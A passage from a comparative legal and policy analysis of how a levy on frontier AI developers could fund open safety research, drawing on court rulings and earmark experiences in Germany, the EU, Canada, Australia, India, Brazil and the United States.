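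The film case also dealt with two problems that a research levy might face. Broadcasters had at first negotiated their contributions, while cinemas paid a rate fixed by statute. Parliament ended that inequality in 2010 with a backdated amendment, and the court allowed the backdating because it made nobody's legal position worse, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The court also approved the commission that chose which films to support. Its members had a weaker democratic mandate than ordinary officials, but the court accepted this because of their artistic expertise. A board of scientists could make the same argument in Germany, but in the United States expertise does not excuse a defect in an officer's appointment.

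### Would AI safety research benefit the developers?

Frontier developers should meet the first German conditions fairly easily, because they are few, make the same kind of product, and are more closely connected to its dangers than other taxpayers are. Responsibility could be harder to establish after the coal ruling, because developers would argue that protection from dangerous technology, like energy security, is the whole public's concern.

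Group benefit is harder to show. Parliament might argue that the levy helps the industry because customers will buy more AI products if they trust them. But developers already do their own safety research, so a court would ask what the state's research adds, as it did with advertising. The government could answer that no developer can produce a safety test that its rivals and the public will accept as independent, which resembles the film industry's position. Still, a study that finds one payer's model unsafe doesn't obviously benefit that payer, and a study that recommends halting sales benefits none of them.

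Parliament would do better to base the levy on the harm that the models may cause. In 2004 the court upheld a compulsory fund for damage from sewage sludge used as fertiliser. Sludge producers paid into the fund, which compensated people whose health or property the sludge harmed. The producers benefited because the fund met a responsibility they already had. On that reasoning, safety research can benefit developers even when its results embarrass them. But research is less directly connected to the harm than compensation is, and no German ruling has settled whether the connection is close enough.

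This justification would limit what the fund could study. Research on how frontier models deceive their testers would fit, but general computer security research would fit less well, since much of the danger there comes from other people's software. Parliament would also need to explain why developers are responsible for a hazard when a customer deliberately misuses a model.

The review condition matters because the field changes quickly. If cheap models from hundreds of small firms came to cause most of the risk, a levy on five large developers would no longer match its justification, and a court could strike it down years after approving it. The law creating a German levy should therefore require a published review every few years and let parliament revise the list of payers.

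A drafter can't always avoid these conditions by calling the levy a tax. In 2017 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a tax on nuclear fuel because the federal parliament may impose only the types of tax that the Basic Law recognises. The government had defended it as a tax on consumption, but power companies use nuclear fuel to produce electricity, and consumers never buy it. The government had to refund more than €6 billion. A tax on the computing power used to train models would probably fail for the same reason, so a German drafter would have to build the tax on an established one, such as the tax on company profits.

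### The European Union's supervisory fee

EU law raises the question of who may fill in the details of a levy's formula. The Digital Services Act requires the European Commission, the EU's executive, to supervise online platforms and search engines that roughly a tenth or more of the EU's population use each month. Their owners pay an annual fee to cover the cost.

Some of the fee buys technical expertise, but it is not a research levy. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) shows that the Commission spent €42.6 million in 2025 on work that the fee covers. Of this, €1 million went to an in-house scientific centre that helps investigators understand algorithms. Like a Californian inspection fee, the fee can pay for research that supervisors need, but hardly for open research.

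The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/1127* (2023) divides the estimated cost of supervision among the services. In simplified form:

basic amount = total cost × (U × T) ÷ (sum of U × T for all services)

U reflects a service's average monthly users in the EU, and T is the share of the year for which the rules covered it. No company has to pay more than 0.05 percent of its group's worldwide profit, and the other companies pay any amount above this cap. If the total were €50 million and a company's services accounted for a tenth of the weighted users, its initial share would be €5 million. If its group's worldwide profit were €4 billion, the cap would reduce that share to €2 million, and the other companies would pay the remaining €3 million.

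Meta and TikTok challenged their fees for 2023. The General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, annulled both fee decisions on September 10, 2025, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2025). The regulation contained the fee formula but not the method for counting users. It specified only that the numbers could come from the companies' reports, requests for information or "any other information available". The Commission had used data from two outside firms, Sensor Tower and Similarweb, and explained its counting method in an annex to each company's bill.

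In *TikTok Technology Ltd v European Commission* (2025), the General Court accepted that the Commission could use one method for every platform. The companies counted users in different ways, and some figures were unavailable to the Commission. But the Digital Services Act required the Commission to set out the detailed fee method in a delegated act. The Commission must consult national experts before adopting a delegated act, and the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, can object before it takes effect. Neither check applies to a method set out in an annex to a fee bill.

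The Commission replied that a delegated act would be impractical because it might have to update the method every year. The General Court rejected this argument because the user count was an essential part of the fee, and the Act allowed for delegated acts precisely so that the Commission could keep up with changes in technology.

The American telephone levy survived although Congress had set neither a rate nor a cap. In the EU courts, the European Commission lost over a much smaller gap because it had used the wrong legal instrument. The EU ruling is narrower than a nondelegation decision because it depends on what the Digital Services Act says about delegated acts. A drafter in the EU should put the rules for measuring the levy base in the same act as the rate formula. If an AI levy is charged on revenue or computing power, that act should specify how officials will measure it.

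### A fee that continued after its annulment

The companies did not get their money back. The General Court found nothing wrong with the duty to pay and worried that immediate refunds would leave the Commission without money for supervision. It kept the annulled decisions in effect until the Commission corrects the defect, but for no more than 12 months after the judgment becomes final.

The Commission appealed the Meta ruling on November 20, 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission filed appeal against General Court judgment concerning Digital Services Act*. The TikTok ruling is also under appeal. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, had not decided either case by the end of March 2026, and the 12 months cannot start until a judgment is final. Meanwhile, the Commission charged another €54.8 million in 2025, and every company paid on time.

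Eleven lawsuits over the fees were open by then, six of them about the 2025 bills. MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026) reports that some of the new cases challenge the use of group-wide profits as well as the user counts. Because the cap depends on profit, a platform with many users pays nothing if its owner makes a loss. This is hard to justify because the cost of supervising a platform doesn't depend on its profits.

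The profit cap would be a serious weakness in an AI levy, because a developer can be very large and still lose money. The Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The fee rules start counting a service four months after notification, so OpenAI's first bill would cover only part of December. If OpenAI's group made no profit in the preceding financial year, the bill would be zero.

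An EU member state that creates its own research levy must also consider the limits on state aid, meaning subsidies that favour particular companies. In Régie Networks (2008), the Court of Justice held that the Commission should have examined a French levy on broadcast advertising together with the local-radio subsidies it funded. If the law requires a levy to fund grants to companies, a flaw in the levy can therefore endanger the grants too. The state-aid rules usually do not cover grants for independent, non-commercial research at universities.

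### Canada's regulatory charges

In Canada, a regulator that has no power to tax may still impose a regulatory charge on an industry. The leading case is Westbank First Nation v. British Columbia Hydro (1999). The First Nation, an Indigenous government, had taxed the property of a power company owned by the province, and the Canadian constitution forbids taxing provincial property. The First Nation argued that it had imposed a regulatory charge, but the Supreme Court disagreed because there was no regulatory scheme for the money to support.

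The court first looks for a regulatory scheme. The usual signs of one are a detailed set of rules, an aim of influencing behaviour, and actual or properly estimated costs. The payers must also either benefit from the regulation or cause the need for it. The court then asks whether the charge is connected to the scheme, either because the revenue pays for it or because the charge itself is meant to change behaviour.

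In 620 Connaught v. Canada (2008), hotels and restaurants in Jasper National Park objected that they paid far more in licence fees for selling alcohol than the park spent on regulating it. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the fees by treating the running of the whole park as the relevant scheme. The park brought the businesses their customers, and the fees raised less than the park cost to run. A large and regular surplus, however, would have made the fees look like a tax.

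An AI research levy could qualify as a regulatory charge if Canada regulated frontier models and used the research to improve the rules. Developers would then be paying for a scheme that their products made necessary. Without such rules, the levy would probably be a tax, which Parliament would have to impose itself or expressly authorize another body to impose. American courts drew a similar distinction in the peach and mushroom cases, but on free speech grounds.

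In 2021 the Supreme Court of Canada accepted federal carbon pricing as a regulatory charge, even though the government returned most of the proceeds to the public. The price itself was meant to reduce emissions, so the revenue did not have to match the cost of regulation. A steep charge on computing power, designed to discourage very large training runs, might pass on the same ground. A charge of 0.4 percent of revenue is too small to change behaviour much, so it would have to be justified by what it pays for.

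The streaming companies' lawsuit tests how far a regulator can go in requiring companies to fund other people's work. In June 2024 Canada's broadcasting regulator, the CRTC, ordered streaming services to contribute 5 percent of their Canadian revenue to funds for Canadian programmes, music and local news. The order applied to services with at least C$25 million in yearly Canadian revenue and no link to a Canadian broadcaster. The CRTC expected it to raise about C$200 million a year.

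Amazon, Apple and Spotify challenged the order in the Federal Court of Appeal, and a trade association for the film studios challenged the part about local news. Spotify argued that the contributions were a tax, which the CRTC had no power to impose. The CRTC's best answer is that in 2023 Parliament expressly let it order spending on Canadian programmes. Its case for the local news contributions is weaker under the Westbank test, because a music service does not obviously benefit from local radio news or clearly cause the need to subsidise it.

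The court suspended the payments in December 2024 and heard the appeals in June 2025. The companies had argued that they could not recover money once the funds had received it, and a company at the threshold stood to pay C$1.25 million a year. Payers of a research levy that goes straight to outside bodies could ask for a suspension on the same grounds. If the regulator held the money until the case ended, payers would find it harder to show that they could not get it back.

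### Why Australia passes its levies in separate acts

Australian law requires almost no connection between who pays a levy and what the money is for, but it has strict rules about how tax laws are written. Under section 53 of the constitution, the Senate may reject a bill that imposes a tax but may not amend it. The lower house could abuse this by attaching unrelated measures to a tax bill, which the Senate would then have to accept or reject as a whole. Section 55 prevents this by requiring a law that imposes taxation to deal with nothing else. Any other provision in such a law has no effect.

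Australian courts start from the definition of a tax that Chief Justice Latham gave in 1938, in a case about a levy on chicory growers. He defined it as a compulsory payment that a public authority takes for public purposes under an enforceable law, and that is not a payment for services. A research levy fits this definition well, since its payers get no particular service in return.

A levy can still be a tax if the money goes to a private body. In 1989 Parliament amended the Copyright Act to make sellers of blank audio tapes pay a "royalty" to a private society, which would share it among the owners of copyright in music that people copied at home. In 1993 the High Court held, by four votes to three, that the royalty was a tax. It was therefore invalid under section 55, because Parliament had put it in a law about copyright.

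In another case that year, the High Court upheld a training levy that Parliament had drafted correctly. Larger employers had to spend a set percentage of their payroll on training or pay the shortfall to the government, which reserved it for training. The court held that the payment was a tax despite the earmark, but a valid one because one act imposed the charge and a separate act dealt with its administration. An AI levy could copy this design by letting developers subtract approved safety research from what they owe, though someone would have to decide which projects counted as safety research.

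The levies paid to Australia's rural research corporations take this form. For an AI levy, one short act would set the rate and who pays, another would provide for collection, and a third would create the research fund and permit the spending. Section 55 also limits most tax laws to one subject and requires separate acts for customs and excise duties, so a charge on imported chips and a charge on developers' revenue could not be in the same act.

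### The same levy in each system

Suppose each legislature charged frontier developers 0.4 percent of their revenue and spent the money on open safety research. Australia's Parliament could do this without showing that developers cause any danger or benefit from the results. The US Congress could do the same in most respects if it used a tax. A Canadian regulator would need a scheme of AI regulation that the research served, and evidence that developers made the regulation necessary. The EU's supervisory fee could cover only research that helps the Commission supervise the developers who pay it. Germany would require developers, as a group, to have a special responsibility for the research and to benefit from it for as long as the levy lasted.

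A demanding test makes a levy easier to attack, but it also gives payers a way to defend the earmark. If a German government spent the money on roads, developers could argue in court that the levy no longer benefited them. In Australia the levy would remain a valid tax, and Parliament could change its purpose by passing another act.

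## Keeping the money for research

In Germany, payers can sue to defend an earmark. In most other countries, researchers rely on whatever protection the statute gives, and governments have found ways around many kinds of protection. Most of these workarounds leave both the levy and the earmark in force.

### Money collected but never released

In 1986 India imposed a research and development cess, a tax raised for a particular purpose, on companies' payments for imported technology. From 1996 the government was supposed to pass the proceeds to a Technology Development Board, which helps Indian firms bring new technology to market.

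Between the 1996–97 and 2017–18 financial years, the government collected about ₹80.8 billion from the cess and gave the board only ₹7.8 billion, or 9.64 percent, according to *Comments on Finance Accounts* (2019), a report by India's national auditor, the CAG. The government abolished the cess in April 2017 but improperly collected another ₹1.9 billion over the next 18 months.

The earmark could fail without anyone openly breaking it, because an Indian cess goes first into the government's main account and reaches its purpose only if the yearly budget sends it there. The central government also has a reason to keep collecting a cess, since it must share most taxes with the states. The constitution lets it keep a cess because a cess pays for something specific. The tax lawyer Mukesh Butani told BloombergQuint that leaving such money unused therefore breaches a constitutional commitment.

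India relied on a separate board to receive the money and an independent auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), to check that it arrived. CAG could publish the shortfall but had no power to transfer the money itself. It had complained about missing transfers of the road and clean-energy cesses since 2010–11, and the officials responsible had done nothing. The government also created a separate fund for its secondary education cess in August 2017, but had still not begun to use it when CAG reported.

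The practice continued after the research cess ended. In 2018–19 the government collected ₹2.75 trillion from 35 cesses and levies and moved ₹1.64 trillion, about 60 percent, into the designated funds, The Hindu reported. By 2023–24 the accumulated shortfall had reached ₹3.69 trillion, according to an opposition member of parliament who cited the auditor's figures in Rediff's *CAG Flags Cess Transfer Shortfall*. A drafter can prevent this by making the transfer automatic, as Congress did for the levy on American health insurers.

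### Money frozen to improve the budget balance

Brazil's National Scientific and Technological Development Fund (FNDCT) receives earmarked revenue from several industries. For years the government placed part of that revenue in a "contingency reserve", where it still appeared in the fund's accounts but researchers could not use it. This made the budget balance look better, because if a fund takes in R$10 billion and spends R$4 billion, the remaining R$6 billion reduces the deficit as much as a spending cut of the same size would. The physicist Ildeu de Castro Moreira, who then led Brazil's main scientific society, put the total frozen between 2006 and 2020 at about R$26 billion in slides for a congressional hearing (Moreira, 2021).

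Congress tried to stop this with a law that passed by 71 votes to 1 in the Senate and 385 to 18 in the lower house, Pesquisa FAPESP reported. The law barred the government from limiting the fund's spending partway through a budget year and from putting its revenue in a contingency reserve, according to Senado Federal's *Sumário Executivo de Medida Provisória*. Unspent money would also stay in the fund instead of returning to the Treasury.

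President Jair Bolsonaro signed the law in January 2021 but vetoed the ban on reserves and a clause releasing the money frozen in 2020. That March, Congress overrode the first veto but upheld the second, so R$4.2 billion stayed frozen, according to Pesquisa FAPESP's *A sigh of relief*. The government published the restored ban only after Congress had voted on the 2021 budget, so former science minister Celso Pansera expected it to have no effect until 2022. About R$5.1 billion of the R$10.8 billion earmarked for the science ministry in the 2021 budget went to reducing the deficit, according to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Successive budget cuts have eroded Brazil’s capacity to fund research*.

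The government kept trying to get around the law. Later in 2021 Bolsonaro signed a bill that took away R$690 million the national research council, CNPq, had been promised from the fund, according to The Rio Times (2021). In 2022 the economy ministry cut the fund to less than half of what Congress had approved, and the scientific society's president called the cut illegal under the 2021 law, The Rio Times reported.

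In August 2022 Bolsonaro removed the ban on reserves with a provisional measure, a decree that takes effect at once but lapses unless Congress turns it into law. The measure capped the fund's spending at R$5.555 billion for 2022 and at 58 percent of expected revenue for 2023, rising to 100 percent in 2027. The government's reasons, quoted in Senado Federal's *Nota Técnica de Adequação Orçamentária e Financeira nº 45/2022* (2022), deserve some sympathy, because Brazil's constitution then limited total federal spending, and each real released to the fund meant blocking a real elsewhere, including in the science ministry's own budget.

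Congress had left one of the protections open to change by decree. A Brazilian president cannot use a decree to change matters that the constitution reserves for a "complementary law", which needs the votes of more than half of all members of each house. Congress had put the rule against mid-year limits into such a law, but it had written the ban on reserves into an ordinary statute, and the decree amended only that statute. Congress let the decree lapse. A list kept by the transport confederation CNT gives its expiry date as February 5, 2023.

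The fund has since recovered. It raised R$15.77 billion in the first eleven months of 2025, more than was forecast in the budget, and the excess was to stay in the fund, according to the minutes of its governing council, CD/FNDCT. The science ministry named the fund's restoration as one reason public investment in science had grown by 30 percent, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Investimento público em ciência e tecnologia cresce 30% no país* (2026).

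The protection has two gaps. The law lets the fund lend companies up to half of its yearly budget, so a government can spend the whole fund while giving scientists less in grants. In a July 2025 letter, SBPC and ABC (2025), the country's leading scientific bodies, asked for 60 percent grants and 40 percent loans in the 2026 budget, as the fund's council and the federal audit court had recommended. The protection also doesn't cover research money outside the fund. In June 2026 a R$300 million block at CNPq threatened payments to about 80 percent of its 102,000 grant holders, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Bloqueio de R$ 300 milhões no CNPq pode afetar pagamento de milhares* (2026). A month later the science ministry approved a strategy that proposed protecting its money from such blocks (Machado da Costa, 2026, in *Ciência busca escapar do teto enquanto Durigan promete apertá-lo*).

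Meanwhile a lawsuit threatened one of the fund's main sources of income, a 10 percent levy on payments that Brazilian companies make abroad for technology. In 2001 Congress extended the levy to royalties, software licences and general services, and companies objected that many of these payments transferred no technology. The graduate students' association ANPG (2025) warned that a ruling for the companies could seriously damage the fund.

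In August 2025 Brazil's Supreme Federal Court upheld the wider levy by seven votes to four. The charge must be linked to the public purpose for which the state created it, according to a summary in *Informativo N. 041/2025* (2025), a bulletin from the federal appeals court TRF6. The payer need not work in technology, and the levy need not benefit the payer's industry. This is nearly the opposite of the German rule, under which the money must benefit the group that pays.

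The ruling may also give payers an argument against diversion. The tax lawyers Rocha and Fernandes explain in *Cross-border tech transfers and Brazil’s tax ‘misread’* that Justice Flávio Dino's leading opinion relied on the revenue going to science and technology. In *STF conclui julgamento do Tema 914 e valida a constitucionalidade da CIDE-Tecnologia*, Guerreiro, de Simone and Nunes read the levy as valid only if the government respects the purpose fixed by law. But the court upheld the levy after the government had spent years freezing the fund that receives the revenue, so a payer would probably need to show a much more complete diversion to escape paying.

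### Money redirected by statute

A legislature can take the money openly by passing a law. Whether that law stands depends mostly on who created the earmark.

California voters created a levy for research in November 1988 with Proposition 99, which added 25 cents to the tax on a pack of cigarettes. It put 5 percent of the revenue, or $12.5 million for every billion packs sold, into an account for research on tobacco-related disease. Another 20 percent went to health education and 45 percent to care by hospitals and doctors. In the mid-1990s, when the state was short of money, the legislature and Governor Pete Wilson moved funds from the research and education accounts into medical care for the poor.

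Health groups sued when California's legislature diverted Proposition 99 tobacco tax money from research and education to medical care. The legislature cannot amend a statute that voters have passed unless the statute permits it. Proposition 99 allowed amendments only by a four-fifths vote of each house, and only if they were consistent with its purposes. In American Lung Association v. Wilson (1996), the California Court of Appeal held that the diversion was inconsistent with those purposes. Medical care was one of them, but the voters had given it separate accounts. The state then resumed full funding of research and education.

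Connecticut's electricity customers had no such protection. They paid charges on their bills for energy efficiency and clean-energy investment under programmes the legislature had created. Faced with a deficit in 2017, the legislature voted to move about $155 million of that money into the state's general fund over two years. Customers, contractors and environmental groups sued. They argued that the utilities' published terms of service were contracts, which the US Constitution stops states from impairing. They also argued that the transfer had turned the charges into a tax that fell unfairly on customers of two private utilities, because customers of city-owned utilities did not pay it.

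The Second Circuit rejected both arguments in Colon de Mejias v. Lamont (2020). The terms of service required customers to pay the charge but contained no promise about how the state would use the money. On the second argument, the legislature needed only a rational reason, and closing a deficit is one. The case concerned energy programmes, not research, but its reasoning would protect a research fund no better. An AI developer that pays a levy to a state has no contract with it either.

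The drafter of a levy statute could try to protect the research money by letting the fund sign multi-year agreements with universities. If the legislature later takes the fund's balance for other uses, the state may still owe money under those agreements. This protects grants already promised, but not the levy's future revenue.

### Money left unspent

Since 1983, American nuclear power companies have owed the federal government a fee for taking away their spent fuel. The fee was a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour and went into the Nuclear Waste Fund. A large reactor paid roughly $8 million a year, and the whole industry paid about $750 million. The government signed contracts promising to start collecting the waste by January 31, 1998, but it has never collected any under those contracts.

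The Energy Department cannot spend the fund's balance until Congress appropriates it. That spending counts against Congress's annual budget limits, while the fees counted as income whether or not anyone built a repository. Legislators who wanted to use the fund therefore had to give up other spending. In 2010 the Obama administration abandoned the planned site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, and Congress soon stopped funding it, but the companies kept paying the fee.

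The statute gave them one useful right by requiring the energy secretary to review every year whether the fee was raising too much or too little. State utility regulators and the industry sued over that review, and in November 2013 the D.C. Circuit ordered the secretary to propose a fee of zero. The department had estimated that the fund could end up anywhere from a $2 trillion deficit to a $4.9 trillion surplus, a range the judges considered useless. It had also based part of its estimate on a site resembling Yucca Mountain while refusing to build there. The department stopped collecting the fee in May 2014.

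The court could stop the fee but could not make Congress spend the balance, which has since grown with interest to more than $40 billion. Taxpayers have separately paid the power companies over $10 billion in damages for the broken contracts. A required review of the rate therefore does much more to protect payers than to ensure that the money is spent as intended. In a research levy, it could even help end the programme, because if the agency is slow to award grants, payers can cite the unspent balance in court.

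Congress can produce the same result deliberately. Since fiscal 2000 it has capped how much can be spent from the federal crime victims' fund each year. Under budget rules, the money held back offsets other spending, although Congress has never repealed the earmark.

### Money that replaces other money

Even if every dollar of a levy goes to researchers, their total funding may rise by much less, because the legislature can cut what it gives them from general taxes. Suppose a government spends $300 million a year from general taxes on AI safety research, and a new levy adds $200 million. If the legislature then cuts the general funding by $60 million, total spending rises to $440 million. The accounts show $200 million of levy money going to research, but research has gained only $140 million, or 70 cents for each dollar collected.

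Supplanting is hard to measure because nobody can observe what the legislature would have spent without the levy. The best evidence comes from American state lotteries, since many states promised the profits to schools. In 1995 Charles Spindler compared trends in school spending before and after seven states started lotteries and found that lottery money had mostly replaced existing funding. Simple trends can mislead, though, because a recession or a change in the number of pupils also affects school budgets.

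William Evans and Ping Zhang (2007) used a stronger design, following many states over time and comparing those that earmarked lottery profits for schools with those that didn't. They estimated that each earmarked dollar raised school spending by 50 to 80 cents, with the rest replacing money the state would otherwise have provided. This is more than critics of earmarking usually expect, and much more than a dollar of ordinary revenue adds to school budgets. But states that earmark lottery profits for schools may already have been planning to spend more on them, which is difficult to rule out completely.

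Elizabeth Bell, Wesley Wehde and Madeleine Stucky (2020) studied lottery money earmarked for universities. States that adopted an earmark raised their higher-education appropriations by about 5 percent. Merit scholarships rose by 135 percent, while need-based financial aid fell by about 12 percent. An earmark can therefore increase total funding while shifting money between groups within the same field. A levy for AI safety research might similarly lead a government to cut its grants for related subjects, such as computer security.

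These estimates may be too optimistic for research. Schools have large budgets, and parents and teachers notice cuts, whereas a research programme funded by general taxes is small and has few defenders. Crowley and Hoffer, who studied a wider set of earmarks, were also more pessimistic.

The usual safeguard is a clause requiring levy money to "supplement, not supplant" other funds. Congress attaches such clauses to school grants and can withhold money from states that break them, but no higher body enforces a clause that a legislature writes for its own levy. A fixed baseline for general funding, such as last year's figure, works somewhat better because anyone can check whether funding fell below it. US law goes further for drug-review fees, suspending them if general funding falls too low.

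### Money the executive will not spend

Impoundment is a president's refusal to spend money that Congress has appropriated. Richard Nixon did it on a large scale. In 1972 Congress provided $11 billion over two years for sewage works, but his administration allotted only $5 billion. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled against the administration in Train v. City of New York (1975), but it relied on the wording of the 1972 statute, not on a general rule about presidential power.

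Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, a president who wants to cancel funding must ask Congress, and may hold the money for 45 days of legislative session while Congress decides. If Congress does nothing, the president must release it. The president may delay spending for a few reasons, such as an emergency or a chance to save money, but not because he dislikes the programme. The Government Accountability Office reports violations and may sue, although it did so only once in the Act's first fifty years.

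In the first half of 2025, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of medical research in the world, cancelled more than 1,800 grants and slowed new ones. GAO concluded in August that NIH had illegally withheld funds. Yet NIH spent nearly all of its budget by the end of September, partly by paying for several years of some grants in advance. Those advance payments left money for fewer projects. An agency can therefore comply with a rule about total spending and still fund much less new research.

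The administration also used the Act's timetable to withhold money until it expired. On August 28, 2025, it asked Congress to cancel $4.9 billion in foreign aid, much of which would expire on September 30. The Act's 45-day period would end after that date, so Congress could keep the expiring money available only by acting, and it did not. GAO considers such a "pocket rescission" illegal. Aid groups sued, but on September 26 the Supreme Court let the administration keep about $4 billion frozen. In a short interim order, the majority thought the Act probably prevented private groups from enforcing it through an ordinary suit against an agency.

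That leaves enforcement largely to GAO, whose findings, including its October 2026 finding on health research funds, do not compel anyone to pay.

A levy statute can remove the deadline that makes a pocket rescission work. If the money remains available until the fund spends it, a president can delay a grant but can't make the money expire by waiting until September 30. Congress could also require the agency to commit a minimum share of each year's revenue by a certain date, and expressly let universities with approved grants sue if the agency does not. These clauses would not help a researcher whose proposal the agency never approved.

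### Appropriations without a yearly vote

A permanent appropriation stops opponents from ending research simply by leaving it out of a budget. New York's energy research assessment, by contrast, needs yearly legislation. The Constitution requires an appropriation before money leaves the Treasury, and opponents of one federal agency argued that Congress must therefore keep voting on the agency's funding.

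The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which Congress created in 2010, regulates lenders. Its director asks the Federal Reserve for whatever the bureau reasonably needs, up to a cap, instead of waiting for a yearly budget. The cap was 12 percent of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation. Payday lenders who objected to one of the bureau's rules argued that this funding arrangement was unconstitutional, and the Fifth Circuit agreed in 2022.

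The Supreme Court reversed that decision by seven votes to two in CFPB v. Community Financial Services Association (2024). Justice Thomas wrote that an appropriation is simply a law that authorises spending from a specified source of public money for designated purposes. The bureau's statute named both. Thomas pointed out that the first Congresses had let the customs service and the Post Office pay their costs from the money they collected, without setting a fixed yearly sum. Justice Alito argued in dissent that an agency with its own permanent income, drawn from another agency that also supports itself, had escaped the control the Constitution gives Congress.

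A research levy easily passes Thomas's test if the statute assigns the revenue to a named fund for named research. Such a levy would look more conventional than the CFPB's arrangement, because the payers would supply the money directly and the Treasury would hold it.

The ruling allowed Congress to fund an agency permanently but did not oblige it to keep doing so. In July 2025 Congress cut the bureau's cap from 12 percent to 6.5 percent in a large tax and spending act, which lowered that year's maximum from $823 million to about $446 million. Earlier drafts would have cut the cap to zero. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, but the Senate passed this act by 51 votes to 50 through reconciliation, a procedure that lets a simple majority change taxes and permanent spending. The bureau's funding was eligible for reconciliation because it was permanent, which had also protected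 it from yearly budgets.

The executive had already shown that it could withhold the bureau's funding without Congress. In February 2025 the bureau's acting director told the Federal Reserve that the bureau would take no money for the next quarter. In November the Justice Department advised that the bureau could lawfully draw only on the Federal Reserve's profits, and the Federal Reserve had been running losses. A federal judge rejected that reading in December. A research statute should direct the Treasury to transfer the levy's revenue on fixed dates, so that the money doesn't depend on an official choosing to request it.

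### Ranking the safeguards

The weakest safeguards are those that an agency or ministry can undo alone. These include budget promises, agreements between departments, and transfers that the law permits but does not require. A statute backed India's research cess, but in practice the finance ministry decided how much to allocate in each budget. California's electricity research surcharge rests on decisions by the utilities commission, so the commission could end it.

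A statute that transfers the money automatically and keeps it available until spent protects it better, because legislators must vote to divert it lawfully. A simple majority is usually enough, as in Connecticut. Permanent appropriations, supplanting clauses and separate trust funds offer the same kind of protection. Holding the money outside the Treasury makes a sweep more awkward, since the legislature must take it from a body with its own lawyers and contracts, but doesn't change the number of votes needed. Requiring a public report helps somewhat because legislators must then divert the money openly. The CAG's reports suggest that publicity is not enough when officials face no consequences for ignoring them.

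Supermajority rules come next, if a constitution or a voters' measure imposes them, but legislatures can still overcome them. Amending Brazil's constitution requires three-fifths of each house to approve the change in two separate votes, yet Congress has repeatedly amended it to free part of the government's earmarked revenue for general use. The share rose to 30 percent in 2016. A government under enough financial pressure can win the votes, particularly if it frees part of every earmark at once, so that no single fund's supporters feel singled out.

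An earmark that only voters can change is the hardest to divert, and the research account under Proposition 99 is the best example. But if the measure contains a mistake or the research loses its value, the legislature may have to hold an election to change it. Proposition 99's four-fifths clause was a sensible compromise because it let legislators amend the measure while a court checked that they stayed within the voters' purpose. Even a voters' earmark doesn't stop legislators from using the levy to replace general funding for research, unless it also fixes the level of that funding.

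Congress cannot offer the two strongest kinds of protection. The United States has no national ballot initiative, and one Congress cannot by statute require a later one to muster a supermajority. A federal drafter can still deny agency officials the power to divert the money and ensure that Congress has to vote to take it.

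## Setting the term and surviving renewal

Opponents of a permanent levy have to pass a new law to end it. If the levy has a sunset, its supporters have to pass a law to renew it, and opponents only need to block that law. Most bills fail, so the side that wins when nothing passes has a large advantage, and the drafter decides which side gets it by setting the levy's term.

### Who gains from a deadline

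A permanent levy puts researchers in the strongest position. They can plan long projects, but they have less reason to answer critics. A fixed term gives bargaining power to anyone who can delay a bill, such as a committee chair, and to the payers, whose support can decide whether a renewal passes. Yearly renewal lets the people who write the budget change the amount or add other costs to the levy each time.

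The number of renewals matters too. Suppose each renewal has a 95 percent chance of success. Over ten years, a levy with a five-year term needs two renewals and gets both about 90 percent of the time (0.95² ≈ 0.90). A levy renewed every year needs ten and gets them all only about 60 percent of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). The annual levy would need a 99 percent chance at each renewal to do as well as the five-year levy, which may be realistic if the renewal is part of a budget the legislature has to pass anyway.

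In *Putting Trust in the US Budget*, Eric Patashnik (2000) studied federal trust funds for pensions, health care, roads, airports and toxic waste to examine whether politicians can bind their successors. He treated budgeting as a form of contracting, in which a government makes promises that people may or may not believe. A trust fund makes a promise harder to break because the people who expect the money can claim a moral right to it.

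Patashnik argued that promises to earmark revenue have some force even though any law can be repealed, but that they still leave later politicians a real choice. He concluded that they work best when they give politicians their own reasons to keep them. This is a problem for research levies, because the companies that pay may not want the research and most of the people who benefit from it don't pay.

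One way around this is to give private parties a financial interest in the promise. *Statutory Contracts*, an article in the Yale Journal on Regulation, recommends spending laws that promise payment to anyone who does specified work. Such a promise would give universities a legal claim, as multi-year grant agreements do, and a strong reason to lobby for the levy's renewal.

### The Superfund taxes

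Congress created Superfund, the federal programme for cleaning up abandoned toxic waste sites, in December 1980. It paid for the programme mainly with taxes on oil and chemicals, and in 1986 added a tax on large companies' income. Officials at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted the programme to avoid competing each year for general tax revenue. Patashnik treated Superfund as proof that supporters can use dedicated taxes to make an environmental programme last, even when influential industries oppose it.

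The taxes expired at the end of 1995. Republican leaders, notably the chairman of the House Ways and Means Committee, refused to renew them unless Congress also relaxed the rules that make companies pay for contaminated sites, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Superfund Taxes or General Revenues*. Congress could not agree on new rules. President Clinton asked Congress every year to reinstate the taxes, but President George W. Bush did not.

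The payers had little reason to want the taxes reinstated. They had owed the money whether or not they had polluted, and a company could pay both the tax and the bill for cleaning up its own site.

The lapse did little harm at first because the fund still held $3.8 billion in 1996, but its uncommitted balance was zero by the end of fiscal 2003. Congress filled much of the gap with general revenue, which covered the whole $1.25 billion appropriation for fiscal 2005. Cleanup still slowed. In fiscal 2002, EPA's regional offices needed $417 million for construction at contaminated sites and got $320 million. The next year another 11 sites could not start construction for lack of money. The lapse was only part of the cause, since many very large sites had reached their most expensive stage at about the same time.

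The programme lasted, as Patashnik's argument would suggest, but its taxes did not. Congress later restored two of them when it needed revenue for large spending packages. The infrastructure act of November 2021 restored the chemical tax at double the old rates, from July 2022 to the end of 2031. The Inflation Reduction Act of August 2022 restored the oil tax permanently from January 2023, at 16.4 cents a barrel, adjusted for inflation. Congress never restored the tax on company income, which it formally repealed in 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Hazardous Substance Superfund Trust Fund* (2025).

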